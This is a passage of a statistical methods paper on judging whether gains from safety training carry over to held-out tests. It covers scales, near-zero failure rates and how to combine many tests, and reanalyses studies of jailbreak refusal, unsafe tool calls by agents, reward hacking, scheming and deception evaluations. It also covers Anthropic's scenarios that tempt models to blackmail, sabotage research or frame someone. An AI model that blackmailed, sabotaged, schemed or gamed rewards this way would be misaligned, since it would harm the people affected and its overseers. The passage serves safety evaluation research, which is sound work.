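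Chance differences between training runs would add to the scatter, so a model could end up above a line by luck. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks. Random differences between runs explained about half, with 32% from the particular pretraining run and 19% from the order of the examples in later training.

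The same models would be good for checking whether familiar-test and held-out scores fall along a line. Chang and colleagues tested them on 1,240 plain harmful requests and 3,212 jailbreaks, and have released the models. The safety data included some jailbreaks, so the shift from plain requests to jailbreaks would be only partly held out.

For agents, the little evidence available suggests that refusal in chat is only weakly related to safety with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with software tools available. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the requests in chat and Llama-3.1-70B refused 76%, but with tools Qwen made unsafe calls on 54% of the requests and Llama on 29%. Command R 7B refused fewer in chat (67%) yet made unsafe calls on only 11%. It used tools on only 11% of the harmful requests, and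 every call was unsafe, so its low rate reflects rare tool use rather than caution. Across the five models, the correlation between refusing in chat and making unsafe calls is 0.13, so models that refused more in chat tended to make slightly more unsafe calls.

Five models are far too few to settle the question. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, but this apparent trade-off vanished (+0.02) when the comparison grew to 18. Scores from more models may not fall on a line either, because *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks often disagree about how to rank models.

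Even if a line fits the two safety scores well, they might rise together only because more capable models do better on both tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Including a capability score as a second predictor, as Shi and colleagues do with a second test, would help show how much of the relationship is due to capability.

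### When failures are close to zero

Successful safety training pushes failure rates toward zero, where small changes in the rate cause large changes in log odds. A rise from 0.5% to 1% is as large in log odds as a rise from 33% to 50%. If the failure rate is zero, the log odds are minus infinity. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small amount, such as 0.5, to the counts of both failures and successes, but the amount is arbitrary.

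The table shows the consequences for a familiar test with 200 prompts and a difficult jailbreak test, assuming a line with w = 0.5 and b = 1.6.

| Failures on the familiar test | Log odds | Predicted failures on the jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200, no correction | −∞ | 0% |
| 0 of 200, adding 0.1 to each count | −7.60 | 10% |
| 0 of 200, adding 0.5 to each count | −5.99 | 20% |
| 1 of 200 | −5.29 | 26% |
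| 2 of 200 | −4.60 | 33% |

Without a correction, a model with no failures on the familiar test can never be above the line, because its predicted failure rate is 0% and no model can fail less often than that. With a correction, choosing 0.5 instead of 0.1 moves the prediction by 10 points, and a single extra failure moves it by 7. Both shifts are larger than the 1 to 2 points by which the most notable image classifiers trained on extra data were above their line.

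In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests across nine versions of a mixed-language test. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, its failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 2.6%. That is a difference of only 2.1 percentage points, but in log odds it is as large as the difference between 16% and 50%.

Fitting the line to counts of failures instead of converted rates solves the problem of zeros on the held-out test, but not on the familiar test, whose score is used to make the prediction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues faced a similar problem with prompts that nearly every model passed or failed, because the difficulty estimates for those prompts diverged toward infinity. They added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values. This makes the fit more stable, but for a model with no failures,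 the assumptions largely determine the result.

Observing more failures would make the estimate more precise. When failures are rare, the standard error of the log odds is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 failures. For a model that fails 0.5% of the time, that would take about 20,000 prompts. On a harder familiar test that the model failed 20% of the time, about 625 prompts would be enough, but changing the familiar test also means fitting a new line.

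## Should gains be counted in points, proportions or odds?

So far, we have calculated the retained share from gains in percentage points. A developer could just as reasonably measure gains as proportions or as changes in the odds of failing. The choice affects whether a gain seems to survive the shift, because "the same gain" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. For example, method A cut failures from 40% to 4% in distribution, but the baseline fails on only 20% of held-out cases. If the gain is 36 points, A would need a held-out failure rate of −16% to match it, which is impossible. A would need 2% if the gain is a 90% cut in failures, or 1.5% if it is a sixteenfold cut in the odds.

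### Three scales

Let b be the baseline's failure rate on a test and t the trained model's rate on the same test. Then

gain in points = b − t,

relative reduction = (b − t) / b,

gain in log odds = ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

On each scale, the retained share is the held-out gain divided by the in-distribution gain.

| Method and scale | In-distribution gain | Held-out gain | Retained share |
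|---|---|---|---|
| A, points | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| A, relative reduction | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| A, log odds | 2.77 | 1.06 | 38% |
| B, points | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| B, relative reduction | 60% | 50% | 83% |
| B, log odds | 1.25 | 0.81 | 65% |

Method B keeps a larger share of its gain than method A on all three scales, but the shares vary a lot between scales. Method A keeps a third of its gain on one scale and two-thirds on another, though both figures come from the same four failure rates.

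The shares differ because the baselines differ. A drop of 10 points halves a failure rate of 20% but removes only a quarter of a failure rate of 40%, so equal differences are unequal ratios. For the first two scales the relationship is exact:

share in relative reductions = share in points × (b_in / b_out).

In the invented example, the baseline b_in is twice the baseline b_out, so switching from points to relative reductions doubles both methods' shares. If the baselines were equal, the two scales would give the same share.

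Relative changes also depend on whether one counts failures or successes, a problem that Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, trace to a medical paper from 1958. Method A raised the share of safe responses from 60% to 96% in distribution, a relative increase of 60%, and from 80% to 92% on the held-out test, a relative increase of 15%. A's retained share is therefore 25% when one counts successes, instead of the 67% found by counting failures. The retained shares in points and log odds are the same for either outcome.

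### Asbestos, strokes and memory

Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether an exposure or treatment has a larger effect in one group than in another. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which asbestos exposure was associated with a rise in lung cancer risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% among smokers. The increase in percentage points was about six times as large among smokers (3.55 against 0.56), but the risk was multiplied by 6.1 among non-smokers and only 4.7 among smokers. Someone deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first should compare points rather than ratios, because clearing smokers' homes would prevent more cancers.

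VanderWeele and Knol also explain that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one can't be the same at every level of the other both as a difference and as a ratio. So if safety training reduces failures and the two conditions have different baselines, the gains must differ in points, in proportion or in both. A smaller gain on one scale is therefore weak evidence of a problem with transfer. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, but researchers often don't. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* found that 45 of 52 articles on clinical trials had compared patient subgroups on a relative scale alone.

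A treatment can have the same proportional effect in two groups but very different effects in points. In an example from Colnet and colleagues, a drug for high blood pressure reduced strokes by 40% both in patients at mild risk and in patients at moderate risk, but the reduction was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. A reader who saw only the points might conclude that the drug barely works in patients at mild risk.

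Psychologists face a further difficulty because they usually care about something that a rate measures only indirectly. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which people learn material under two conditions and take a memory test after 5 or 20 seconds. The chance of a correct answer falls further in one condition, but whether people forget faster there depends on how that chance relates to the quality of a memory, which is usually unknown. Loftus draws four possible curves for this relationship. Two imply faster forgetting in that condition, one implies no difference and one implies the reverse. A researcher who wants to know how well a model learned to be safe, rather than how often it fails, has the same problem.

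### Comparisons that hold on every scale

Some comparisons come out the same on any scale that preserves the order of failure rates. The simplest compare the rates themselves. For example, method A fails less often than method B on both tests, whichever of these scales is used.

Only some comparisons of gains give the same result on every scale. If the held-out failure rates before and after training both lie between the two in-distribution rates, the held-out gain is smaller on every scale. Method A meets this condition, because its failure rate falls from 20% to 8% on the held-out test and from 40% to 4% on the in-distribution test. Loftus describes such cases as crossovers. The model fails less often on the held-out test than on the in-distribution test before training, but more often after training.

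Method B's failure rate fell from 40% to 16% in distribution and from 20% to 10% on the held-out test. These intervals overlap and neither contains the other, so a scale that stretches low failure rates enough can make the held-out gain larger. The average number of prompts per failure is one such scale. It rose from 2.5 to 6.25 in distribution, a gain of 3.75, and from 5 to 10 on the held-out test, a gain of 5, so the retained share is 133%. This scale isn't absurd, and similar cases occur in everyday life. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who has to cover 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

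B retains a larger share of its gain than A on all three scales in the table, but a different scale can reverse this order too. Suppose a developer sorts failure rates into three bands: poor (above 30%), fair (9% to 30%) and good (below 9%). Method A moves up two bands in distribution and one on the held-out test, so it retains 50% of its gain. Method B moves up one band in distribution and none on the held-out test, so it retains none of its gain.

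Crossovers seem to be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in one year of a psychology journal and judged only four to be of the kind that no change of scale can remove. They also warn about borderline cases, in which two of the four rates are equal. ReDiR's results on Ministral are one such case, since both observed rates after training were zero. The held-out interval, 0% to 41.0%, fits inside the in-distribution one, 0% to 78.6%. The true intervals nest this way only if the true held-out rate after training is at least as high as the in-distribution one, which two observed zeros can't establish.

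Sampling error can also create a crossover. If each test had 200 prompts, the difference between method A's 4% and 8% would have a standard error of 2.4 points, so the crossover could be due to chance.

### Graded scores

Economists have studied when a comparison of changes holds on every scale. Difference-in-differences estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change over time in places that adopted it with the change in places that didn't. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the policy. Equal changes in dollars are usually unequal changes in percentages, so the assumption may hold on one scale and fail on another. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that it holds on every order-preserving scale only if the whole distribution of outcomes would have changed equally in both groups. If the outcome is wages,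 for example, the share of people earning less than any given wage would have to change by the same amount in both groups.

For yes-or-no outcomes, equal changes in the average always meet this condition. Scoring a failure as 10 instead of 1 multiplies both gains by ten, so the retained share stays the same. This holds only for changes to the score given to each response. But converting a whole test's failure rate to log odds can change the comparison, as methods A and B show.

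The theorem matters more when a judge grades responses for harmfulness. Suppose grades run from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and training moves 20% of responses from grade 5 to grade 3 in distribution and 20% from grade 3 to grade 1 on the held-out test. The average falls by 0.4 on both tests, so the retained share is 100%. A developer who thinks the worst responses do far more damage might count grade 5 as 10. The in-distribution gain would then be 1.4 and the held-out gain still 0.4, a share of 29%. Readers couldn't see this from the averages alone, but they could from a table of how many responses received each grade.

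### ACTR in trained and held-out languages

The results for ACTR, the multilingual method of Zhang and colleagues, show that a single language can matter a lot on one scale and little on another. Zhang and colleagues held out Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, and tested all ten languages on the same jailbreak benchmark, MultiJail. They report an average of 1.63% for the trained model across seven languages, including English, which was not a training language. The average of about 1.8% for the six training languages is calculated from the published figures by removing English.

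| Languages | Before | After | Gain (points) | Relative reduction | Gain (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six trained | 16.1% | 1.8% | 14.3 | 89% | 2.35 |
| Four held-out | 23.5% | 1.3% | 22.2 | 95% | 3.17 |
| Swahili only | 62.9% | 1.3% | 61.6 | 98% | 4.88 |
| Held-out without Swahili | 10.4% | 1.3% | 9.1 | 88% | 2.20 |

Across the four held-out languages, the retained share is 156% in points, 107% in relative reductions and 135% in log odds. Without Swahili, the shares are 64%, 99% and 94%. In points, the gain grew by about half under the shift with Swahili included, but shrank by about a third without it. Excluding Swahili makes little difference in relative reductions, because ACTR removed about nine-tenths of the failures either way.

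Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method teaches safe behavior that doesn't depend on the language. For Qwen, the relative reductions support this better than the large drop in Swahili does, because Swahili had far more failures to remove. Vietnamese may be an exception, since its failure rate fell by only 67%, from 6.7% to 2.2%. The published rates imply 315 prompts in each language, so Vietnamese failures fell from 21 to 7, and a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 23% to 86%.

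The held-out rate fell from 23.5% to 1.3%, and the trained rate fell from 16.1% to 1.8%. The held-out gain is larger on every scale because the held-out rate started higher and ended lower. This depends on the half-point difference between the two rates after training, which could easily be chance.

ACTR transferred much less well on Google's Gemma4-12B, although Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as similar. Failures fell from 8.4% to about 1.8% in the trained languages, a 79% reduction, and from 9.4% to 5.6% in the held-out languages, a 40% reduction. The retained share is 56% in points, 51% in relative reductions and 34% in log odds. The two baselines are so close that much of the gain is lost whichever of these scales is used. To reverse this finding, a scale would have to count the step from 9.4% to 8.4% as a bigger improvement than the step from 5.6% to 1.8%, which would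 be hard to justify.

### The case for each scale

Points are the right scale for counting expected harm, because multiplying a gain in points by the number of requests gives the number of failures prevented. For every 1,000 jailbreaks like those in the test, ACTR would prevent about 616 failures by Qwen in Swahili and 44 in Vietnamese. A developer would also need to know how many jailbreaks the model receives in each language. The Vietnamese gain would prevent more failures if attackers sent more than 14 Vietnamese jailbreaks for each Swahili one. Loftus's worry about hidden quantities doesn't apply, because the aim is to count the failures themselves.

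Colnet and colleagues give another argument for points. To carry an effect measured in points over to a new population, researchers need to adjust only for differences that change the effect. With other measures, they generally also need to adjust for differences that change the baseline risk. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, this argument works only over a limited range of baselines. For example, Method A can't repeat its 36-point gain on a test where the baseline fails only 20% of the time.

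Relative reductions are better for comparing tests of different difficulty. If safety training worked like a filter that catches 90% of harmful responses in any language, the relative reduction would be 90% on every test, but the gain in points would depend on the baseline failure rate. Training that adds failures needs a different measure. Colnet and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette. It multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same amount, so the ratio of survivors stays constant, unlike the ratio of deaths.

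There is some evidence from medicine that relative effects vary less between studies than differences in points. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference*, reanalyzed 64,929 meta-analyses, each pooling several studies of a treatment. In about 40% of them, effects varied more between studies when measured in points than when measured as ratios, and in 10% to 15% they varied less. Zhao and colleagues call this supporting evidence rather than proof, because their measures of variation are uncertain. Nobody appears to have done the same analysis for safety training, so it is still an assumption that relative reductions vary less there too.

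The main weakness of proportional reductions is that they obscure differences close to 100%. A 99% reduction looks almost the same as a 98% reduction but leaves half as many failures. Proportional reductions also ignore the starting failure rate, so a drop from 0.4% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 40% to 20%.

Unlike percentages, log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a low baseline doesn't cap the gain. They suit a theory of behavior in which each prompt puts a certain amount of pressure on the model to comply, and training raises the model's resistance by a fixed amount. If the pressures follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, training changes the log odds by the same amount on every test, however hard its prompts are. But nobody knows whether models work this way, and Loftus's four curves show how much can depend on it.

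As with effective robustness, log odds magnify noise when failures are rare. After training, Qwen failed on 4 of the 315 Swahili prompts. Two fewer failures would have raised the gain from 61.6 to 62.2 points and the relative reduction from 98% to 99%, but the log-odds gain from 4.88 to 5.58. If a model has no failures either before or after training, neither the relative reduction nor the log-odds gain can be calculated. In its guidance, Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, treats studies with no events in either group as uninformative about both kinds of ratio.

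## How should results from many held-out tests be combined?

Researchers often test safety training on many held-out shifts and then summarize the results in one number. That number depends on how much weight each test gets, so two summaries of the same tests can rank the same methods differently.

Suppose we add two held-out tests, one in a new language and one with a new tool, to the original test of methods A and B. The untrained baseline fails often in the new language and rarely with the new tool.

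| Held-out test | Baseline | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| New language | 60% | 30% | 36% |
| New tool | 2% | 4% | 1% |

The next table summarizes these failure rates in eight ways, assuming 200 prompts per test.

| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 13.3 points | 11.7 points | A |
| Median gain | 12 points | 10 points | A |
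| Tests improved | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |
| Tests significantly improved | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Tie |
| Worst case: highest failure rate | 30% | 36% | A |
| Worst case: smallest gain | −2 points | +1 point | B |
| Mean of ratios (average relative reduction) | 3% | 47% | B |
| Ratio of means (mean gain / mean baseline rate) | 49% | 43% | A |

### Mean of ratios or ratio of means?

The last two rows both give an average proportional reduction in failures, but for method A one is 3% and the other is 49%. The mean of ratios averages the relative reductions on the individual tests: (60% + 50% − 100%) / 3 = 3%. The ratio of means divides the mean reduction in percentage points by the mean baseline failure rate: 13.3 / 27.3 = 49%. A's failures with the new tool rose by only 2 points, but this doubled them, which cancels nearly all of the improvement on the other two tests in the mean of ratios.

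*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) points out that the ratio of means is a weighted mean of the ratios, with the denominators as weights. In the example, the language test gets 60/82 of the weight, or 73%, and the tool test gets 2%. The paper adds that there is no consensus on which average is better and that researchers often don't mention which one they used.

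The mean of ratios and the ratio of means can give opposite results about which of two sets of values is larger. In a ten-row example from *Computing the Fewest-turn Map Directions based on the Connectivity of Natural Roads* (2010), one set is 50% larger than the other by the mean of ratios but 7% smaller by the ratio of means. The mean of ratios can also give opposite results depending on which quantity is the denominator. In an example from *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a modified computer system is 2.6 times faster than the original if one averages its speedups, but 2.6 times slower if one averages its running times as multiples of the original's.

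For summarizing computer performance, Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, recommends an arithmetic mean of the raw values if equal absolute changes matter equally, and a geometric mean if equal proportional changes do. The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product. For method A, the fractions of failures left on the three tests are 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, and their geometric mean is 0.74, a reduction of 26%. For B the reduction is 47%. Unlike in the mean of ratios, a doubling on one test and a halving on another cancel exactly in the geometric mean.

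A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, though, so a method with no failures on one test would have an average reduction of 100% however badly it did on the others. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark that uses geometric means, limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that extreme values don't dominate.

The ratio of means is the right choice for a developer who wants to know what share of failures the training would prevent. If users sent the three kinds of request equally often, method A would prevent 49% of the baseline's failures. If some kinds were more common than others, the developer could weight each test by how often users sent that kind of request.

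When all the held-out tests share one in-distribution test, averaging the retained shares gives the same result as dividing the average held-out gain by the in-distribution gain, because every share has the same denominator. Method A's average share is 13.3/36 = 37% and Method B's is 11.7/24 = 49%. But a developer who trains against ten kinds of misbehavior may have a separate in-distribution test for each. If the gain on one of those tests is tiny, the share computed from it can be large enough to dominate the mean, as can also happen when averaging across training runs.

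The median is less sensitive to such a ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the OpenAI study that introduced the performance gap recovered, reports the median of that ratio across its language tasks and gives results for chess and reward modeling separately. But a median can hide serious failures. Method A's median gain would still be 12 points even if it failed every time with the new tool.

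### Counting improved tests

Counting the tests that improved doesn't require a common scale, whereas averaging their scores does. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommends against averaging scores from unrelated tests, because the average is meaningless if the scores aren't comparable, and because a single extreme result can determine it. He makes an exception for sets of related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. By that standard, averaging failure rates on one jailbreak benchmark across languages is reasonable, but averaging a refusal rate with an honesty score is much less so.

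Reviewers in public health often have to combine studies that measured their outcomes in too many ways to average. Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020), in *The effect direction plot revisited*, reanalyzed such a set of studies on whether warmer housing improves health. For housing condition, nine of ten studies found an improvement and one had mixed results. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, nine clear results would all go the same way only 0.4% of the time. For general health, five studies found an improvement and one a deterioration, and a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time by chance. Counting how many of half a dozen tests improved is therefore weak evidence unless they all agree.

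A count also leaves out the size of each change, so Method A's 2-point loss with the new tool counts as much as its 30-point gain in the new language. *fev-bench* reports an average error alongside its win rate for this reason.

Researchers sometimes count only statistically significant improvements, hoping to exclude chance results. Hilton Boon and Thomson followed guidance from Cochrane that calls this practice unacceptable. The count depends on the size of each test as well as the effect, so a developer could raise it by adding prompts to each test. Demšar imagines one program beating another on all 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. The count would be zero, though the first program is almost certainly better.

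Some summaries are also easier to manipulate than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a leaderboard's tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the typical number was 13 for the mean score and 12 for the median. It was also 12 for pairwise majority, in which one model beats another by winning on more tests, which is similar to counting improvements over a baseline. The mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats, was the hardest to manipulate, at 22 tests. A safety study with a single baseline doesn't get this protection, because it compares its model with only one other.

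### Averages and worst cases

A good average can hide a few tests on which training did nothing or made the model worse. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) describes this as a common concern in research on changing data. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which adding irrelevant text to prompts helped on some items and hurt on others. These effects largely canceled out in the mean, but results on the worst-affected items became much worse.

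Whether to report the average or the worst case depends partly on who chooses the prompts. Ordinary users send a mixture of requests, so a traffic-weighted average estimates how often they will see a failure. An attacker can look for the weakest condition, so the worst case is more relevant. For example, the safety-trained Apertus model failed far more often in Zulu than in Galician, and an attacker can translate a request into Zulu.

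The worst case is hard to estimate, however, because the lowest measured result is partly due to measurement error. Suppose training improved safety by exactly 9 points on each of 53 tests, and each measured gain had a standard error of 5 points. The smallest measured gain would be about −2 points on average, so the training would seem to have done harm on at least one test. With three tests, the smallest would average about +5. The worst case from a large set of tests will therefore usually look worse than one from a small set, even if the training is equally good.

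A model may also perform much worse in use than in the worst tested condition. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares image classifiers by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images a classifier handles worst. One method slightly outperformed the others on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the researchers changed which images made up the smallest group.

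### Beneficial traits on 53 evaluations

The study of beneficial traits by Jagadeesh and colleagues, published by OpenAI in June 2026, has an unusually large set of held-out tests. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's responses that score well. Five percent of the training data consisted of conversations, written by language models, that test 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, such as law and education. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline started from the same model and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mixture.

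On new trait conversations, the trained model scored 0.607 against this baseline's 0.406, an in-distribution gain of 20.1 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran both models on 53 other evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and similar topics. The trained model did better on 44, including 30 where the improvement was significant, and did significantly worse on 3. The mean gain was 9.1 points.

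Sixteen of the evaluations drew their data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the table lists these separately. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the published figures.

| | All 53 evaluations | 16 with production data | Other 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 44 (83%) | 14 (88%) | 30 (81%) |
| Mean gain | 9.1 points | 3.6 points | 11.5 points |
| Mean gain / in-distribution gain | 45% | 18% | 57% |

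One could report that 83% of held-out tests improved, that 45% of the gain carried over to them, or that only 18% carried over to realistic production data. The training transferred slightly better to production data than to the other tests when measured by the share of tests that improved, but less than a third as well when measured by mean gain.

Jagadeesh and colleagues use the production results to argue that test recognition isn't the only reason the model behaves well. The 14 improvements support that, but the mean gain was smaller, and test recognition could explain part of the difference. Training may also have had less to improve because most ordinary conversations already went well.

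The retained shares are only a rough guide because the evaluations measure different things. A point on a test of medical advice, where a grader checks a response against a doctor's criteria, isn't equivalent to a point on a test that counts instances of cheating, so dividing their average by a gain on the trait test gives a percentage with no clear meaning. If OpenAI had chosen more evaluations on which scores rise easily, the 45% would have been higher with no change in the model.

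### Training on health alone

Results from a second model show how much the scales matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the model's standard data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior, then tested it on evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. The mean gain was 11.3 points and the median 12.6, so a few very large gains weren't inflating the average. The next table gives four results, with the headroom share calculated assuming a perfect score is possible.

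| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-trained model | Gain (points) | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 | 31% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 6.8 | 17% |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 | 72% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 3.7 | 23% |

The gain on the coding tasks was six times the gain on the alignment questions in points, but less than half as large as a share of the possible improvement. The last two rows also show the problem with counting significant results, since the gain of 4.3 points was significant and the gain of 3.7 points was not.

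The health-trained model is stronger evidence of transfer than the main experiment because its training data had so little in common with the tests. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on the trait conversations, excluding any about health or science, still improved on health evaluations. The mean gains of 11.3 and 9.1 points cover different evaluations, so they don't show that health data alone works better than the full set of traits.

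A further control showed that the reward also mattered. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas it improved significantly on seven when they rewarded beneficial behavior.

### How much evidence is in 53 tests?

If the 53 evaluations were independent and training had no effect, a split as uneven as 44 to 9 would occur about one time in a million. But the evaluations overlap. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average was usually between −0.019 and 0.029. They conclude that the evaluations have something in common, which training on broad traits might improve.

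Even a correlation this weak makes a large set of tests much less informative. If n tests all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is about as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. With n = 53 and ρ = 0.107, that is about 8. This is a rough guide, because the correlation describes differences between finished models, and the gains from a single kind of training could be more closely related or less.

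The weak correlation also means that the average depends on which evaluations researchers include. Even evaluations of the same kind of behavior can give different results, and Jagadeesh and colleagues mention two tests of reward hacking that weren't strongly correlated. A mean over 53 evaluations weights each equally, so adding five more tests of deception would make the result depend more on deception.

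### Did the model just refuse more?

Refusals could have raised many of the scores at once. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points.

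That average overstates the held-out effect because 7 of the 20 evaluations test traits the model was trained on. The mean gain on those seven is 19.9 points. On the other 13, the mean gain is 6.1 points and the median is 5.4, and the trained model improved on 12 of them. Refusal therefore doesn't explain all of the transfer, but the mean gain on the 13 is about 31% of the mean gain on the seven, and the same doubts about scales apply to that percentage.

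The results also vary a lot between evaluations. In a test of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, refusals rose from 27.3% to 37.4%, but the score on answered prompts rose by only 0.2 points. In the test of reward hacking on impossible coding tasks, refusals fell slightly and the score on answered prompts rose by 21.8 points. Comparing only answered prompts is an imperfect check, because the prompts that one model refused may have been the hardest.

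### A retained share of 320%

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether instructions to behave badly would undo the training. They averaged the scores on five health and mental health evaluations, first with an ordinary prompt and then with instructions to take on a persona, such as one that gives misleading medical advice. If the ordinary prompt is treated as in-distribution and each persona as a shift, the retained share is the trained model's lead with the persona divided by its lead with the ordinary prompt, which was 0.060.

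| Persona | Baseline | Trained model | Lead | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 | 100% |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 | 108% |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 | 320% |
| Harmful mental health | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 | 398% |

With the harmful medical persona, the trained model's score fell by about a quarter, to below what the baseline scored with an ordinary prompt. The share is still 320% because the starting lead was small. A reader who saw only that figure might think the trained model became safer with the persona.

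Comparing how much each model's score fell is more informative. The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. The difference of 0.132 has a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.212, so the trained model was clearly harder to steer toward bad advice. The two models responded about the same to the helpful persona, which suggests that training hadn't simply made the trained model less responsive to instructions.

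### "Teaching Claude why"

The main measure in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) was the average rate of misbehavior in three fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
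| Scenarios like the test, better responses | 29 million | 3% |
| Scenarios like the test, better responses | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The model resisted the temptation in every scenario from the 30-million-token set (a token is a word or part of a word), but training on these examples removed less than a third of the misbehavior. To get better responses, Anthropic gave the model instructions encouraging ethical reasoning while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. The resulting examples more often explained why the bad action would be wrong.

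But the benefit of training on scenarios like the test didn't extend to broader held-out auditing measures, in which an automated system checks for many kinds of bad behavior. The advice data, which was much less like the three scenarios, matched the best result on them with about a 28th as much data. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment.

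The quality of the responses mattered a great deal in both kinds of data, so the difference between the data and the test doesn't by itself explain this success. Anthropic had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its written principles more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

These results show the direction of each change, but they can't be used to calculate a retained share across the two kinds of test. The scenario result is the percentage of cases in which the model misbehaved, while an auditing score can be in any units its designers choose. Suppose misbehavior fell by 20 percentage points in the scenarios and the auditing score improved by 0.5 on a 10-point scale. The retained share would be 0.5 divided by 20, or 0.025. Multiplying every auditing score by ten would raise it to 0.25, though the model's behavior would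 be the same. If both tests used the same scale, rescaling would multiply both changes by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

A result of no change is an exception because it is zero in any units. If training on scenarios like the test truly had no effect on the auditing measures, its retained share was 0% on whatever scale Anthropic used. We can say only that the model trained on advice improved on both the test and the auditing measures.

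## When do the metrics disagree about the same results?

When both tests use the same scale, the gap and the retained share come from the same four failure rates, and the identity that links them shows why they disagree. Let G_in and G_out again be the two safety gains in points. Subtracting t_in = b_in − G_in from t_out = b_out − G_out gives

t_out − t_in = (b_out − b_in) + (G_in − G_out).

The raw gap is the baseline's gap plus the gain lost under the shift. This is −20 + 24 = +4 points for method A and −20 + 14 = −6 points for method B. Both methods lost part of their gain, and B's gap is negative only because the held-out test was already 20 points easier for the baseline.

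An easier held-out test also hid poor transfer in the multilingual study by Neuwinger and colleagues. Olmo's gap after training was only 0.5 points, but the baseline's gap was −9.2 points, so the held-out languages gained 9.7 points less than the training languages. The held-out languages started out safer and ended up slightly less safe, so their gain is smaller on every scale if the half-point difference at the end is real.

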